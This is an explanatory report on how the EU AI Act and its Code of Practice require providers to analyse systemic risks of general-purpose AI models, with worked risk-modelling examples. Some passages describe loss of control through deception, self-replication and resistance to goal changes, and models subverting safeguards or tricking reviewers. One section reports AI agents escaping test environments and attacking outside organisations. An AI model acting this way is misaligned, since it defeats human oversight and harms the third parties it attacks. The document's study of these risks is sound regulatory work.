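# Analysing the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models: methods, scientific standards and agreement between assessors

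## What counts as a systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern particular uses of AI, such as in healthcare or the courts. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many companies build their own products. It requires providers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks". These obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can now demand a provider's technical documents, test a model itself, order corrections and fine the company.

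Independent experts spent nine months drafting a Code of Practice to go with the law, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the law. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") covers systemic risk, from identifying a risk to deciding whether it is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text.

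### The legal definitions

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. The model is the trained network itself, while a chatbot or coding assistant is a system that contains one. Because "significant generality" is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough indicator, which is that the model was trained using more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. This indicator is not conclusive. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 operations.

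Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but the Act does not specify how an analyst should combine the two. Suppose one harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would cost 10 billion euros, while another is certain to happen that year and would cost 10 million. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected loss of 10 million euros for both, yet few people would treat them alike.

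Under Article 3(65), a risk from general-purpose AI models is systemic if it is specific to their high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. The impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code turns this definition into three essential characteristics, and a risk must have all three to count as systemic.

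The most restrictive condition is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard shifts as those models improve. The European Commission says explicitly that it has no fixed level in mind. On the natural reading, a risk that a much weaker model would create equally is not specific to these capabilities, however serious it is.

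Under the definition, harm to health, safety or rights can establish a "significant impact on the Union market", as can economic damage. Spread across the value chain means spread from the provider, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A flaw in one model can reappear in thousands of applications without their developers knowing about it.

The Code adds six contributing characteristics, which strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic:

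- it grows with the model's capabilities, or first appears at the frontier of capability;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise fast, perhaps faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- its effects are permanent or very hard to undo;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

An engineered epidemic that a small group starts with a model's help would show nearly all six characteristics. A slow decline of trust in the news would have wide reach and be hard to reverse, but it would show little speed.

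### Which providers have the duties

The Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51 in the European Commission's edition, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the threshold is for the total number of operations, not their speed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

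A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the threshold or foreseeably will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards. The Commission holds that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks even if its provider has mitigated them, since the duties exist partly to secure that mitigation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

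Article 55 sets out the duties of providers whose models are classified as posing systemic risk. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), they must evaluate their models, test them adversarially (deliberately try to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the models against theft and misuse.

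### Where the risks come from, and the four that no provider may skip

The Code sorts the sources of systemic risk into three groups, which are a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances and other features of its setting. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. An affordance is something its configuration or surroundings make possible, such as access to tools that act on a live computer network.

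A model's capabilities, propensities and affordances can vary independently. A model with strong hacking skills, no inclination to use them unasked and no network connection is dangerous mainly in the hands of a malicious user who can supply the connection. The same model with network access and a tendency to pursue goals beyond its instructions may do damage without a malicious user. A provider can also change a model's affordances, and therefore its risk, overnight by connecting it to new tools, without retraining it. The Code therefore includes additional tools among the possible grounds for updating a model's risk report.

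Providers have to look for systemic risks of their own accord, starting from the five kinds of harm in the definition (to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society). Four risks they must analyse in any case. The Code calls these the specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** A model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by increasing the damage they can do.
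- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible origins include misalignment with human intentions, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- **Cyber offence.** A model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.
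- **Harmful manipulation.** A model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that recruitment tools built on one widely used model screen 10 million applications a year from qualified members of a minority, and that a small bias makes the model reject 1% of these applications that it would have passed had the applicants belonged to the majority. The bias would cause 100,000 rejections a year, though no single employer would notice it. The impact is significant and spreads through the value chain. The specificity criterion is harder to meet, because a far weaker model could carry the same bias.

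Official texts differ on whether a risk must be specific to frontier models to count as systemic. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that deserve attention, and it describes systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capability (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*). *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) goes further and treats bias in widely used models as a systemic risk whether or not the models are at the technological frontier. It proposes measuring reach by the number of people who interact directly with a model. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code, by contrast, urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.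 Recitals guide the reading of a law but do not override its articles, so the narrow view has the stronger textual argument. Under that view, bias would still qualify if advanced capability explained the harm, for example because employers hand whole hiring decisions to a model only once it is good enough to make them.

A job-market shock is nearly the reverse. It fits the definition of a systemic risk well. If models became able to do most of the work of some large occupation, and firms replaced staff within a year or two, the harm would come directly from advanced capabilities, reach the whole Union market and spread through the value chain as companies adopted products built on the models. Recital 110 and the Code's examples of risks to consider both mention economic security. The law's duties suit such a shock less well, because they apply to one provider and one model at a time. Each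 provider can argue, perhaps correctly, that its own model makes little difference while its competitors sell similar ones. A job-market shock is also not among the four specified risks, and a provider could examine it briefly and conclude that it does not stem from its model.

The third case is a model that repeats a weapon recipe already published in textbooks. Chemical and biological weapons are on the compulsory list, so the provider has to analyse the subject whatever it thinks of this recipe. But repeating the recipe adds little for someone who could have opened the book, and an old, weak model can do it too. The answer changes when a model helps with what the textbook leaves out, such as diagnosing a failed step, adapting a procedure to the equipment at hand, or combining scattered sources into a workable plan. The risk depends on how much the model adds to the means people already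 have, and a dangerous-looking sentence in its output is weak evidence of that.

### The wider notion in the literature

Researchers use "systemic risk" more loosely. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, began with 1,781 documents from academic databases. Three reviewers independently screened titles and abstracts, leaving 86 papers. The team used these to identify 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The sources include knowledge gaps caused by AI's complexity, harms that are hard to perceive, and unclear responsibility.

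The team adopts the Act's definition but takes it to mean large-scale threats to societies or economies, which in effect drops the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. Their use of the term also differs from the one in finance, where systemic risk means that one institution's failure brings down others until the whole system collapses. The taxonomy is descriptive. The team recorded what academics have written about and did not judge how plausible any of it is, so the inclusion of a category among the 13 is not evidence that the harm is likely.

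The Code covers more of this list than its four specified risks suggest. Control, warfare and security have close counterparts among the four, and harmful manipulation covers part of information and democracy. Discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, animal welfare and concentrated power all appear among the types and examples of risk that providers draw on when they look for further risks. Irreversible change appears only as a contributing characteristic, and governance failure has no real counterpart. The larger difference is that Uuk and colleagues find that systemic risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source, whereas three of the four compulsory risks are easiest to picture as events (an attack, an intrusion, a model that nobody can shut down). Events are easier to attribute to a model, which may be a good reason to begin with them, but doing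 so leaves the slow harms to a provider's own initiative.

### Does the concept have enough content?

In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes a more basic criticism. He argues that systemic risk in the Act is a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to whatever the best models can currently do, which doesn't identify any specific danger. The compute threshold doesn't either, since a model below it may be hazardous in the wrong setting and one above it may be harmless. In Carey's view, the law therefore puts off deciding which risks count, and the companies that build the models end up deciding because they have the expertise. He expects them to favour risks that are easier to measure technically, and cites the third draft of the Code, which moved risks to fundamental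 rights to a secondary list.

He also sees a gap between the rules for models and those for systems. The heavy duties apply to the model, while an application built on it may be subject only to light transparency rules, even though people encounter the risk through the application.

The final Code addresses some of this criticism. Signatories must treat the four specified risks as systemic, and they must consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software into which others will build their models. The Code also restores fundamental rights as one of the five types of risk that providers must consider, though not as a fifth specified risk. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four when it described what providers must address. Much of the objection about delegation still stands. Providers decide whether any other risk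 is systemic, and they set the capability levels at which the four specified risks become unacceptable, subject to the AI Office's assessment of their reasons.

The usual defence of the open wording is that a fixed list would soon be out of date. One of Carey's examples supports this. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, following the scientific advice of the time. Experts later came to think that removing the large fish damaged the breeding stock, which meant that a precise rule had locked in a mistake. The compute threshold, the most precise element in the Act's scheme, is also becoming outdated. The chairs of the Code drafted it assuming that some 5 to 15 providers would have the duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory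 threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

This is a good argument against a closed list, but a weaker one for leaving the open part to companies. A public body could keep a list and revise it, and the chairs asked for regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years. How well that would work would depend on whether the body actually revised the list. Article 51(3) already lets the European Commission change the compute threshold, and the Commission describes the threshold as under review, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

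## The steps of a risk analysis

In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, a provider with these duties first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose (Commitment 2), then analyses each of them (Commitment 3), then decides whether they are acceptable (Commitment 4). It may go ahead if they are; otherwise it must add safeguards or tighten security and start again from identification, because a safeguard can change which risks matter. For example, restricting a model to vetted customers shuts out most amateur criminals but makes a stolen customer account more valuable.

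A provider has to complete this full process at least once before it puts a model on the market. It describes its general method in a Framework, which covers all its models. It reports the results for each model in a Model Report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the day of release.

### From identification to an estimate

Identification produces a list of risks, which always includes the four specified ones. For each risk, the provider then writes one or more risk scenarios, which describe how events could lead to harm. The Code requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". In later tests, testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, so a scenario about amateurs requires less of the testers than one about professionals.

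The following example and its figures are invented. A company is about to release a model that is good at writing software. In the company's scenario for cyber offence, a ransomware gang can rent malicious software but cannot discover new security flaws. The gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in the remote-access software used by European hospitals and to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw). It then locks the patient records of several hospitals at once and demands money.

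Analysis has five elements, which may overlap and which the provider may have to repeat. Measure 3.1 calls for model-independent information, meaning facts that do not depend on the model. The provider can get these from incident databases, published research, market analyses, forecasts, expert interviews or surveys of the people affected. In the hospital case, this work suggests that 20 gangs would attempt such an attack, that each has a 1% chance per year of obtaining a working exploit without the model, and that one working exploit in four leads to an outage across several hospitals. The experts also agree that finding the flaw is the hard part. The figures will go into the risk model and the estimate. The experts' remark is useful immediately, because the Code requires background information to shape the design of the tests. A team that skipped this step might test how well the model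 writes fraudulent emails, which the gangs can already write without it.

Model evaluations, which come under Measure 3.2, use the scenario, the background information and the model to measure what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. Methods range from question sets to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Here the team builds 50 tasks, each using a piece of software with a flaw that became known only after the model's training data ended. The model exploits the flaw in 15 of the 50 tasks when its safeguards are off and it has hacking tools. When the safeguards are on, testers posing as the gang obtain a working exploit in 3. The Model Report has to include a comparison of the risk in these two conditions.

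The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed task, because a fixed test finds only what its designers thought to look for. Suppose a tester notices that the model is good at locating backup servers inside a network. The team then has to rewrite the scenario, which had assumed that hospitals would restore their records from backups within two days.

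Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) combines the scenario, the background information and the test results into a structured account of how the harm comes about. In this scenario, the gang gains access to the AI model, obtains an exploit, enters the hospitals before the software's maker repairs the flaw, wipes the backups and locks the records. The AI model changes how the gang obtains the exploit and wipes the backups, and the tests provide evidence about both steps. No test of the AI model shows how quickly hospitals install repairs, so the team returns to background research for that. The next section describes the techniques of risk modelling.

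Under Measure 3.4, the provider uses all of this, together with what it knows about serious incidents, to estimate probability and severity. The estimate may be a verbal score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Without the model, each gang has a 0.25% chance per year of causing an outage (1% × 1/4). If the 20 gangs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one outage per year is about 5%. The team judges that the model, with its safeguards on, raises each gang's chance of a working exploit from 1% to 3%, which brings the yearly chance of an outage to about 14%. It also judges that the loss of backups would raise the damage from an outage from 50 million to 100 million euros.

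Someone has to judge how the test tasks relate to real attacks, because three successes in 50 tasks do not imply that a gang's yearly chance triples. This judgement is harder than the multiplication, and an error in it could easily outweigh any error in the test score.

### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider compares it with criteria that it has set out and justified in its Framework. For the four specified risks, these must include risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined in terms of a model's capabilities. A provider may add other measures, such as propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also estimate in the Framework when it expects a future model to reach that tier. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria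 if tiers are unsuitable.

A provider may not simply compare the test result with the tier. It has to include a safety margin, which must allow for uncertainty in three places:

- the sources of the risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, since tests may fail to bring out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been wrong before;
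- the safeguards, which people may bypass or switch off, and which the model itself may subvert.

In the hospital case, suppose the company has set a tier at 40% of the exploit tasks, measured with safeguards off, above which only vetted customers may get help with writing exploits. The model scored 30%. But when outside testers examined the company's previous model with better tools, they scored 12 percentage points higher than the company's own team. If the same gap applies again, the true figure is 42%, and the company should treat the tier as reached. The 12 points correct only for the weakness of the test and include no margin for later improvements to the model or for failed safeguards.

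The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and the provider to give the details in the Model Report. It gives no figure for the margin and no method for calculating it.

If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the provider must take measures before proceeding, which can mean withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The company in the example limits exploit-writing to vetted customers and carries out a second round. Testers without a vetted account now succeed on 1 task instead of 3. The team lowers its estimate of a gang's chance of a working exploit to 1.5%, and of the yearly chance of an outage to about 7%, compared with 5% without the model. The company judges whether that is low enough using criteria it wrote itself.

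A company might also argue that its model adds little danger because a competitor already sells one that is just as dangerous. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office said at a meeting with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026 that providers may use such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules of evidence and procedure.

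### After release

The fifth element of analysis, post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5), begins when the model goes on sale. Its sources include user feedback, incident reports, reward programmes for outsiders who find faults, and searches of public forums and known malicious software. It provides evidence on whether the risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs revising. At the July meeting, the AI Office explained that analysis of how people use a model can be part of this monitoring and inform several steps of the risk assessment.

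Providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning the models produce. Providers may not normally delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

Two months after release, the company in the example finds a free program that runs the model in a loop and lets it retry exploits until one works. Using this program from an ordinary account, outside evaluators solve 9 of the 50 tasks, compared with the 1 that the company's testers had solved. The estimate of 7% no longer has a basis, so the company has to analyse the risk again.

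Measure 7.6 makes this kind of revision compulsory. A provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the risk being acceptable. The Code gives these examples:

- a condition has arisen under which, according to the provider's own earlier report, the case would no longer hold;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs;
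- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one;
- developments have materially undermined the external validity of the tests (the degree to which their results hold outside the test), have materially improved the available test methods, or suggest for some other reason that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

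The last item can apply even when nobody has changed the model. In the hospital case, a stranger's free program is enough to trigger it, because the original test did not allow such repeated attempts. An improved test method can have the same effect, so an assessment that was sound at release can become outdated.

If the provider makes the change that triggers the update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Under the Code, updates for other triggers are due within "a reasonable amount of time", with no number of days specified. A provider must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, even without a trigger. This does not apply if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" (explained below)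 for every identified risk.

### Comparison with ISO 31000

Much of this sequence follows ordinary risk management. Under the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the general risk management guideline of the International Organization for Standardization, an organisation should define its scope and risk criteria, and then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat its risks. Evaluating means comparing the result of the analysis with the criteria. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping accompany these steps. Commitments 2 and 3 of the Code match identification and analysis, the acceptance decision matches evaluation, the safety and security measures match treatment, and the Model Report matches the record. The Code places monitoring inside the analysis, while ISO 31000 treats it as a separate activity that covers the whole process.

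The two differ more in whose interests count. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The effect can be good or bad, and a company may keep a risk, insure against it, or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. Under the Act, risk means harm, and most of that harm falls on people outside the company. In the hospital case, insurance would protect the company from claims but would not make patients safer, so it would not make the risk acceptable under the Code.

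ISO 31000 is guidance for any kind of organisation and prescribes no particular test. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the model and, in most cases, outside evaluators, and it requires the organisation not to proceed while the risk is unacceptable. Both leave the organisation to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Uneven standards

The Code asks for different levels of quality in different parts of the analysis.

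| Element | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|
| Background information (3.1) | breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk" |
| Model evaluations (3.2) | "at least state-of-the-art"; in a full assessment, also "high scientific and technical rigour" |
| Risk modelling (3.3) | "at least state-of-the-art" methods |
| Risk estimation (3.4) | "at least state-of-the-art" methods |
| Post-market monitoring (3.5) | "appropriate"; "best efforts" for information on when a model will reach the next tier |

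The Code's glossary places "state of the art" at the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves. The standard is still relative, because it requires the best that the field can offer, and in a young field the best may be poor. Rigour, by contrast, concerns the quality of the result itself and consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

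In the hospital case, the standard of rigour applies to the finding of 3 successes in 50 tasks but not to the judgement that a gang's yearly chance rises from 1% to 3%, although the final estimate depends equally on both. The Code still requires some openness about such judgements. In the Model Report, the provider must describe the results of the modelling and explain the assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also be able to justify its choice of methods if the AI Office asks.

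Between full assessments, providers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, often automated, at trigger points such as a certain amount of training or a wider release. These lighter tests do not have to meet the detailed requirements for evaluations. A worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment, but if a light test misses a new capability, the rigorous test may come only with the next scheduled assessment.

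Providers can also skip part of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify for a given risk, the model must raise no materially different scenario, score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (standard test sets), and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model is the obvious candidate. Its provider still has to identify the risks and justify the comparison, but does not need independent outside evaluators before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also does not have to make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of its Model Report.

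The reference model must normally have gone through the full process. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without it, provided that the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Newer frontier models will rarely benefit from these older references, because they score higher. Small gains in capability may be a more lasting problem. The Code lets a provider disregard them if they do not materially increase the risk, and it does not expressly prevent a model that used the exemption from later serving as a reference. If the AI Office allowed that, the gains could add up over several releases.

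### The argument over flexibility

The recitals of the Code justify this flexibility on grounds of proportionality and innovation. Scrutiny should match the risk, providers need not repeat work that is still valid, and the best methods are still evolving. The Code regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Without this flexibility, a company that released ten minor variants in a year and tested each for the four specified risks would need forty such periods, and much of that effort would go into models weaker than ones already on sale. Risk modelling also calls for flexibility because specialists have not agreed on a method, and a detailed rule could lock in a poor one, as happened with the fishing nets.

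The main drawback of flexibility is that it makes results hard for outsiders to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that evaluations have concentrated on ordinary public release and covered other settings less consistently, such as programmes that give trusted users special access. In the hospital case, a competitor's score of 30% on 50 easier tasks would look identical to the company's, but the two would not be comparable.

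*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) makes the related point that regulators abroad can use an evaluation only if its specification is clear enough for them to interpret. A third objection is that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers raise it in an open letter, reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), and argue that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

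These objections apply more to letting providers choose how they report than to letting them choose their methods. The AI Office could ask every provider to state its baseline, assumptions and risk model inputs in a common format without locking in any technique. It could then rerun the company's calculation with a gang's chance of success at 2% or 6% and see how much the conclusion depends on that one judgement, even while specialists disagree about the best way to model the risk.

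### Legal standing and enforcement

Providers that do not sign the Code may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance, but following it does not by itself guarantee compliance, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Most of the leading developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta did not. Meta has the same legal duties but cannot rely on the Code to show that it meets them.

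The Commission's powers have been in force since 2 August 2026. If the documents it demands under Article 91 of the Act are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out publicly on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

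The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-market monitoring. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

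Some parts of the Code now have guidance on how to interpret them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It is indirectly relevant to risk analysis because, under one of the arrangements that the Code presumes to be sufficient, an executive who does not also run research or product development is responsible for conducting risk assessments.

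The first case to test the rules on risk analysis concerns incidents during model testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions in early November. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

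Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research and development done before a model is on the market, but KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that the duties in Article 55 extend to risks from developing the models. The Code supports the reading that the Act covers these incidents, though it cannot settle what the Act means. Its signatories promise to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

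In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

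## Risk models: from a capability to a harm

In the hospital case, the company could measure how many flaws its AI model exploited, but the harm it had to assess was an outage across several hospitals. A risk model connects the measured capability to the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building means laying out the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk, such as a dangerous capability) to a harm.

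### Scenarios, threat models, thresholds and safety cases

A risk model can combine several risk scenarios, each of which follows a single course of events. To build a risk model, the company has to work out which steps are necessary, which have alternatives, and what evidence bears on each.

In cybersecurity, a threat model describes how an adversary might attack a system. Touzet and colleagues treat it as a risk model that includes someone who intends harm, though some sources use the term more widely. In the narrower sense, an AI agent that deletes a hospital's records by mistake belongs in a risk model but not a threat model.

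A capability threshold is a level of performance that triggers a precaution, such as the 40% score above which the company in the hospital case lets only vetted customers write exploits. Anyone can check a score against such a threshold, but the comparison doesn't show how many outages the vetting prevents or whether it is enough. The company could set the threshold by using a risk model to work out the score at which the expected damage becomes unacceptable.

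A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The writer starts from a main claim, such as that the AI model gives ransomware gangs no significant help, and splits it into smaller claims with evidence for each. The writer also lists "defeaters", conditions that would make the argument fail. One defeater here would be that the testers did not bring out everything the model can do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to build safety cases into their risk frameworks.

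Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. The writer of a safety case needs only enough evidence to support its claim, so paths to harm that the claim does not cover may go unexamined. Writers also tend to replace a claim they cannot test with a related one they can. For example, they may make a claim about performance on laboratory tasks instead of performance against real hospitals. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom they cite, warns that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

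High confidence is also hard to reach. If an argument rests on ten independent claims and the writer is 99% sure of each, the writer can be only about 90% sure of all ten. At 95% each, the figure drops to about 60%. Touzet and colleagues admit that a risk model with many uncertain factors has the same problem. They recommend using risk models as evidence within safety cases, which seems sensible, since a company that claims to have dealt with all the main hazards needs some account of what they are.

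### Techniques from older industries

Most techniques for building risk models come from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

In a **fault tree**, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Suppose the event is that a hospital group loses its patient records for more than a week, which requires attackers to get in and then destroy the backups. In a given year, they have a 3% chance of getting in by exploiting a software flaw and a 5% chance of getting in with a stolen password. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 7.9%. If attackers who get in have a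 40% chance of destroying the backups, the chance of the unwanted event is about 3.1%.

Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. The two here are an exploited flaw with lost backups and a compromised password with lost backups. Because both include lost backups, halving the chance of losing them halves the chance of the event, while halving the chance of an exploit only lowers the chance of the event to 2.6%.

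A fault tree works if the analyst can list the causes in advance. This is possible for a reactor, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses. In the hospital case, a tester found by chance that the model was good at locating backup servers. The same model would then raise the probabilities at two points of the tree, and an analyst who updated only one of them would underestimate the risk.

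In an **event tree**, the analyst works forwards from an initiating event through a series of yes-or-no questions. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, an AI model that can devise convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access). The analyst asks whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, then whether existing defences miss those attacks, and then whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. If the chances of a yes at each successive step are 50%, 20% and 10%, the worst branch, where all three happen, has a probability of 1%.

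Fixed probabilities work better for modelling mechanical parts, such as valves, than for modelling criminals, because criminals learn. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt and makes 100 attempts. If nothing changes between attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If the first 50 failures teach the attacker enough to double the chance of success on each remaining attempt, it is 78%. Defenders learn too, so a model with fixed probabilities can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

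In **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. In an extended version, the analyst also ranks the failures, commonly by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Touzet and colleagues apply FMEA to the training that developers use to make an AI model follow human intentions. This training could fail by rewarding outputs that trick human reviewers, and the model might later take harmful actions that nobody asked for. On scales of 1 to 10, this failure might score 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, compared with 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 for a frequent crash that everyone notices.

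Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) assumes that a system has parts with known functions. An AI model gets its internal structure from training, and its developers can seldom say what a particular part does. FMEA is also designed to find malfunctions, but an AI model that writes a working exploit for a gang has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense.

**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) is used to identify harm that can arise from interactions between parts of a system, even when no part has failed. The analyst draws the system as controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, and looks for instructions that would be unsafe in some situations. For example, an automated filter might approve a request for a laboratory protocol because the user has disguised its purpose, and the human who could overrule the filter might react too late.

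STPA deals with people and organisations better than the tree methods do, but it identifies unsafe situations without estimating their probabilities. It also requires the analyst to know who controls what. A provider may no longer know this once other companies have built products on its model, or once users can download the model and run it themselves.

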